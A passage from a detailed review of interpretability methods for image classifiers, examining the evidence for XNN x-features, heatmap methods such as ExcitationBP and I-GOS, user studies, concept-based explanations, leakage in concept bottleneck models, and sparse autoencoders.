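The Oregon State group's own results also count against ExcitationBP. In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) blurred a heatmap's highest-ranked pixels a few at a time and measured the classifier's confidence as they went. The deletion score is the average of those measurements, so lower is better. On 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, ExcitationBP scored 0.204 at full resolution, the worst of the five methods tested. The best, their new method I-GOS, scored 0.034. That gap is large, but I-GOS has an advantage because it searches directly for pixels whose removal lowers the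 score, and these were heatmaps of whole classes, not x-features. In the reverse test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, ExcitationBP did better and came third.

The retrospective adds that heatmaps of this type tend to highlight strong edges, whether or not the classifier depends on them. In the journal paper, the second x-feature's heatmap for bedrooms marked the corners of picture frames and windows, which Qi and colleagues took as a surprising insight into how the classifier recognises a bedroom. Frames and windows also have some of the strongest edges in a bedroom photograph, so the pattern could come from the heatmap method rather than the classifier.

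In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer another explanation of why randomising a network's weights changes the results of these methods so little. They argue that discarding negative terms makes the result resemble the input image. Active units have weights that point in roughly the same direction as their input, so adding up those weights, without the negative terms that would cancel some of them, approximately rebuilds the input. This happens even with random weights, as they prove for a network with one large hidden layer. In a trained network, the background tends to drop out because it does not activate the higher layers, leaving the outline of the object.

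The two accounts make different predictions. If convergence fully explained the heatmaps, any change to the upper layers should leave them intact. Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in those layers instead of randomising them, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. They conclude that such a heatmap shows which information from the image the network used, not how much each pixel mattered. Their theory covers rules that discard negative terms, so it applies only partly to the contrastive version, which brings some back at the top. If it holds there too, a bright forehead in a goldfinch heatmap would mean that information about the forehead reached the x-feature, but not that the x-feature would fall if the forehead were gone.

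In the journal paper, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that better heatmap methods now exist, but argue that the comparison was fair because XNN and the single heatmap both used ExcitationBP. The DeepLIFT results partly support them. DeepLIFT passes the randomisation test, yet people did no better with it than with ExcitationBP, so the single heatmap's poor results were probably not due only to a bad method. But a fair comparison does not make either set of heatmaps accurate. In the retrospective, the group concedes more, saying they came to believe that explanations of a whole class cannot be credible without reliable heatmaps for single images.

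### Better heatmaps, and more than one per image

I-GOS was the group's first attempt to supply them. It searches for a mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, that lowers the classifier's score f as far as possible when the masked pixels are blurred:

minimise f(I·M + B·(1 − M)) + g(M)

Here I is the image, B is a heavily blurred copy, and g penalises masks that are large or ragged. An ordinary search follows the slope of f at the current mask and can get stuck. I-GOS averages the slope over a series of steps towards the fully blurred image, where the score is known to be low, which usually leads to a better mask.

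A mask can also lower the classifier's confidence without covering what makes an object recognisable. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, Qi and colleagues suggest, blurring a small break in each leg may be enough. The follow-up, iGOS++, therefore also requires that the classifier recognise the object from the masked pixels alone. When the group applied it to a classifier that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, the heatmaps sometimes fell on characters printed in a corner of the image. This led the group to check whether the classifier could diagnose patients from the characters alone, and they confirmed that it could for some patients. Removing the characters from the data made the classifier work better on new images.

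While developing I-GOS, the group noticed that the classifier could sometimes recognise an object from a small patch alone, yet removing that patch made no difference, so another patch had to be enough too. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 squares and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. For about 80 per cent of photographs, ten squares or fewer were enough. About 30 per cent had more than one such set when sets could share at most one square, and about 18 per cent did when they could share none.

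A single heatmap cannot show whether two bright regions are both necessary or whether either would be enough. XNN's x-features can mark the regions separately, but they do not show which would be enough alone. Shitole and colleagues built structured attention graphs to show this. Each graph starts with up to three different sets of image squares, each sufficient for the classification, and shows the classifier's confidence as squares are removed one at a time.

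They tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. Each student saw ten pairs of partly covered photographs and predicted which one in each pair the classifier would score higher. Students with a graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and an expected 5 for guessing. According to the retrospective, accuracy rose from 57 per cent without an explanation to 86 per cent with a graph, but did not improve with the heatmaps. Students with a graph were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the heatmap groups were not.

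The task suited the graphs, which list the classifier's confidence on partly covered versions of the same photograph. Students could click on an option to highlight the entries that overlapped with it, so they could partly look up the answer. An earlier version without the highlighting reached only 66 per cent. Students also took about 70 per cent longer with the graphs than with heatmaps. Still, I-GOS barely helped people here even though it did far better than ExcitationBP on the deletion test, so a more accurate heatmap is not necessarily more useful.

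### What to ask people

In the retrospective, the group draws on these studies to recommend objective measures over surveys of trust. It reports that simple heatmaps often increased people's trust in a network while leaving their ability to predict its output unchanged, or even reducing it. The gull study supports this advice, since participants were about as confident with one heatmap as with seven but sorted the birds less well with one.

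The group also criticizes studies that measure how well people do the classifier's own task. People learn visual categories quickly, as they did with the cancer cells, so they will mostly agree with an accurate classifier whether or not they understand how it works. In the retrospective, the group suggests testing people on several classifiers of different quality and asking them to predict what each will do. Scoring participants' gull answers against the classifier's predictions was a step in this direction, but participants who had only learned to tell the species apart would also have scored well wherever the classifier was right. They would do badly with a classifier that often confuses herring gulls with western gulls, because they would have to understand the classifier to predict its mistakes.

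The group also worries that studies with people are too small. People tire quickly, so a study can cover only a few classes, and readers may suspect that the researchers picked the ones where their method works. In the retrospective, the group proposes working as drug researchers do, starting with small studies, moving on to larger ones, and publishing the failures too. They add that computer science journals and conferences often discourage papers that test an existing method on a large scale, because those papers offer no new method.

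## Whether the features are concepts, and how other concept methods differ

The Oregon State group trained XNN without a list of human concepts, so an x-feature may not match an idea a person would recognise. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives two reasons for this choice. People and machines may reason differently, so an explanation in human terms could mislead. A network may also have learned something for which people have no concept yet. The group mentions Go and chess, where people have gained insights from such networks. Qi and colleagues add early-stage cancer, which a network might detect reliably before doctors know what patterns to look for.

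Qi and colleagues expected a kitchen classifier to use the stove, but the first x-feature marked cupboards and kitchenware and the second marked lamps. For bedrooms, the first x-feature marked the bed, as they expected, but the second surprised them by marking frames and windows. They took it to represent rectangles in general. They argue that training on known concepts would not have produced these surprises.

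The examples support only part of the argument, even if the heatmaps are right, which is doubtful for the rectangles. Nobody had thought to look for lamps or rectangles, but both have ordinary names, and a method that tests human concepts could have checked for lamps as soon as someone suggested it. If an x-feature captured something people had no word for, they might well mistake its heatmaps for noise.

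### One feature for two things

Only male downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head. The first x-feature marked this spot in photographs of males, but marked stripes on the head and body in photographs of females. Qi and colleagues suggest that because the most telling feature existed only in males, training combined it with other features in the same x-feature to cover the females.

The retrospective generalizes from this case. Suppose a class has six images, three with feature A and the other three with feature B, and either feature is enough to identify the class. An x-feature that responds to "A or B" is high on all six images, so it predicts the class perfectly, and it need not overlap with any other x-feature.

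Only the reconstruction term of the loss could separate A from B. Suppose Z has one unit for A and another for B, with activations (1, 0) on the first three images and (0, 1) on the other three. The merged x-feature has the same value on all six, so the decoder's best estimate is always (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25 per unit. With q set to 10, the penalty before averaging is 2 ln 3.5, or 2.51. Two separate x-features would reduce the penalty to zero, and the pull-away term would stay at zero because they are never active on the same image, so in this case the loss favours separating A from B.

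The argument in the retrospective therefore starts from "a mixed representation of A and B". If a single unit of Z fires on both, the merged x-feature rebuilds it perfectly, and nothing in the loss rewards separating them. The group notes that units in deep networks often fire on several distinct things. But mixed units are not quite enough for the argument, because two of them can together distinguish A from B. If one has an activation of 1 on A and 0.5 on B, and another has the reverse, the decoder can't rebuild both without that difference. The argument works only if all the units that the decoder rebuilds respond equally to A and B, or if the decoder leaves out those that don't, as the log penalty allows.

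A simple test could check whether a classifier can tell male woodpeckers from females using Z alone. If it can, the layer kept the distinction, and the fault lies in the loss or the training. The group says such merging was common in its experiments. It argues that preventing it would take a loss that favors x-features that each explain only "one thing" as people understand it. This is very hard to measure automatically, and one alternative was to ask people.

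### What people could name

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues showed five annotators the heatmaps for twelve bird species, with 44 to 60 photographs of each species. They included only the x-features that passed their 90 per cent rule and did not sort the heatmaps by x-feature. The annotators grouped heatmaps that seemed to show the same thing, named each group, and left out any they could not interpret.

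For most species, the annotators left roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the heatmaps unnamed. Most photographs had at least one named heatmap, but most annotators named every heatmap for fewer than half the photographs. They largely agreed on which heatmaps to leave unnamed. Some of these fell on the edge of the photograph or on the background, while others made sense but were too rare to form a group.

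Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared the named groups with the x-features in both directions, using purity, the measure from the gull study. They report averages of about 0.66 for how well a named concept maps to one x-feature and about 0.5 for how well an x-feature maps to one concept. Both averages look slightly too low, because the figures for the twelve species in their tables average 0.71 and 0.57. The researchers apparently divided by 13 instead of 12. Either way, one x-feature often covered several named concepts, as in the woodpecker case.

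Some of the higher scores mean little. The northern fulmar had the highest purity from concepts to x-features, 0.90, but only 73 heatmaps for 60 photographs. If one x-feature supplied 60 of those heatmaps, even a random grouping of all 73 would score at least 0.82.

The annotators' groups matched one another better than they matched the x-features. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues paired each annotator's groups one-to-one with another's, 78 per cent of the heatmaps that both had named fell into matching groups. The annotators agreed less on names, giving equivalent ones to only 57 per cent of the matched heatmaps. The researchers suggest that explanations could use the named groups directly where x-features and concepts do not correspond. With one annotator's groups, the explanation for 88 per cent of black-capped vireo photographs was "eye" alone, which might lead someone to question the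 classifier. The names describe heatmaps produced by ExcitationBP, so they are only as reliable as that method.

### Other ways to find concepts

Other methods differ from XNN in who supplies the concepts, whether those concepts account for the whole output, and whether the original network has to change.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Whole output? | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | Training | Yes, one class score at a time | Unchanged |
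| Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | The user's example images | No | Unchanged |
| Interpretable basis decomposition | A labelled vocabulary | Partly | Unchanged |
| Automated concept-based explanation (ACE) | Clusters of image segments | No | Unchanged |
| Completeness-aware discovery | Training | As far as possible, for all classes | Unchanged |
| Concept bottleneck | Usually human labels | Yes, by design | Trained to use the concepts |

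TCAV is the best argument for letting people choose the concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. To test whether stripes matter for zebras, a user collects some striped images and some random ones. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations in one layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs on which a small step in that direction raises the zebra score. Kim and colleagues typically repeat the process 500 times with different random images, and reject a concept whose scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

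The user can test a specific worry, such as whether a classifier responds to gender, while XNN shows only what its x-features capture. But the score uses only the sign of each effect, so it doesn't measure how much stripes contribute to the zebra score. A human label also doesn't guarantee what the direction represents. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted striped images by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first.

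Interpretable basis decomposition, from 2018, splits a prediction into contributions from labelled concepts. Qi and colleagues write that its reliance on an existing vocabulary prevents very high faithfulness, though they did not test the method.

Like the Oregon State group, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues object in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that people may fail to think of the right concepts. Their method, ACE, cuts photographs of one class into segments at three resolutions, clusters segments with similar activations, and gives each cluster a TCAV score. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at.

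People found ACE's clusters coherent. Thirty participants tried to pick the odd image out of six, and they were right 99 per cent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 per cent with hand-labelled ones. Clustering by similarity makes coherent clusters likely, and it should also put a woodpecker's red spot and its stripes in different clusters. However, ACE does not recompute the classifier's score. The classifier reached about 80 per cent of its original accuracy when only the segments from the five most important concepts were visible.

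Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that ten concepts can each have a high TCAV score and still explain a model poorly. They train a small network to turn concept scores back into activations, run these through the classifier's own upper layers, and measure the accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

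With 50 classes, chance accuracy is 0.02. If the classifier's accuracy is 0.90 and the concepts give 0.70, completeness is (0.70 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.77. The method searches for concepts that make completeness high while keeping them distinct and coherent.

The Oregon State retrospective describes its faithfulness measure as similar to completeness but "much earlier". Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did report XNN's errors on the class scores in 2018, a year before this paper. But reproducing the classifier's mistakes improves faithfulness, which compares scores, and not completeness, which counts correct labels. Completeness also keeps the classifier's upper layers, which XNN replaces with a sum.

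Yeh and colleagues also tested their method on generated images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Participants identified all five shapes from the concepts their method found, compared with three from ACE's. This test would suit XNN, because merged x-features would be easy to spot when the true concepts are known.

### When a concept smuggles in the answer

A concept bottleneck model builds human concepts into the network. It learns to predict labelled concepts, such as a red forehead, and then predicts the class from those values alone. Its explanation should therefore be complete, but the values can carry information beyond the concepts, a problem called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the study of leakage to two papers from 2021.

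Suppose a model gives "red forehead" a value of 0.9 on goldfinches and 0.8 on other birds with red foreheads. Both values correctly indicate a red forehead, but the last layer can use the difference to identify the goldfinch. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this "task leakage", meaning that the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does. In "inter-concept leakage", the extra information is about another concept.

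Accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that even random concept vectors keep separable classes separable with high probability, once there are about as many vectors as the image representation has dimensions. Low leakage can also mislead. Of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage scored well only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

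X-features are even more prone to leakage, because training rewards them for carrying information about the class score. An x-feature that copied the score would be an extreme case. Leakage has no exact meaning for an x-feature until someone names the feature, because there is no true value to compare it with. But once a reader calls one "red forehead", they will assume its contribution comes from the forehead.

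The CUB dataset offers a way to check this, because its labels cover the colours of bird parts. The test would compare only photographs labelled as showing a red forehead. If the "red forehead" x-feature is still higher on goldfinches than on other species, it contains evidence of the species beyond what the label records. That evidence could be a finer shade of red, which would be harmless, or it could be the appearance of the wings. Qi and colleagues did not run this test.

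### Many features instead of five

Sparse autoencoders have a similar name to SRAE but a nearly opposite design. *ESSI* (2026) traces them to work from 2006 and 2011, before XNN. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active on any input. The aim is for each feature to represent one concept, even where single units in the layer mix several. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) puts the number of features at between twice and over 100 times the number of activations in the layer. For Z, that would be from about 8,000 to more than 400,000 features, compared with XNN's five for each class.

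The extra room makes merging less necessary, since A and B can each have their own feature. But 100,000 features are too many to name by hand, so researchers usually use a language model to describe what the images that activate a feature have in common. The features also describe the layer as a whole, so finding the ones that contribute to a goldfinch score takes another step. Even then, the list can be long. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which combines sparse decomposition with concept bottlenecks, uses at least 650 concepts to describe each image.

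The usual training objective is to reconstruct the layer rather than preserve the model's output. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, show that if the rest of the model changes its output by at most L for each unit of change in the layer, the output error is at most L times the reconstruction error. A perfect reconstruction therefore preserves the output exactly, but when L is large, the bound allows a large output error even if the reconstruction error is small.

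Some researchers instead train the autoencoder end to end, penalising any change in the model's output when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This penalty is closer to XNN's faithfulness term, except that the rebuilt activations still pass through the model's own upper layers. XNN cannot rely on reconstruction to guarantee faithfulness, because its decoder rebuilds only part of Z.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested sparse autoencoders on the same bird dataset that Qi and colleagues used. They trained the autoencoders on the outputs of two general image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and checked whether the features matched human labels such as a striped belly. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features, which suggests that the autoencoders often split a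 concept that people treat as one. With CLIP, every type of autoencoder still scored well below simple classifiers trained on the labels, so much of the information in the model did not appear as separate features.

Klotz and colleagues then used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird at a time, and recorded whether the matching features switched on or off correctly. For one common type of autoencoder, larger sets of features matched the labels better but responded to the edits much worse. A feature can therefore correlate with a label across a dataset without depending on what the label describes. They recommend sets of moderate size. Two earlier measures of interpretability gave trained and untrained autoencoders nearly the same scores on the birds, so good scores on those measures are weak evidence of interpretability.

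*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even a clear set of example images doesn't show whether the model uses a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a way to name features without example images. The researchers give a vision-language model a blank white image, artificially activate one feature, and have the model describe the image. The name then reflects the feature's effect on the model. XNN's x-features have no such effect because they are in a side branch.

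Comparing features with human labels counts a feature as a failure if it captures something real but unlabelled. The edited photographs are more useful for XNN because they can also show what an x-feature responds to besides its apparent concept. If someone edited only the goldfinch's forehead, the "red forehead" x-feature should fall and the "golden feather" one should stay about the same.
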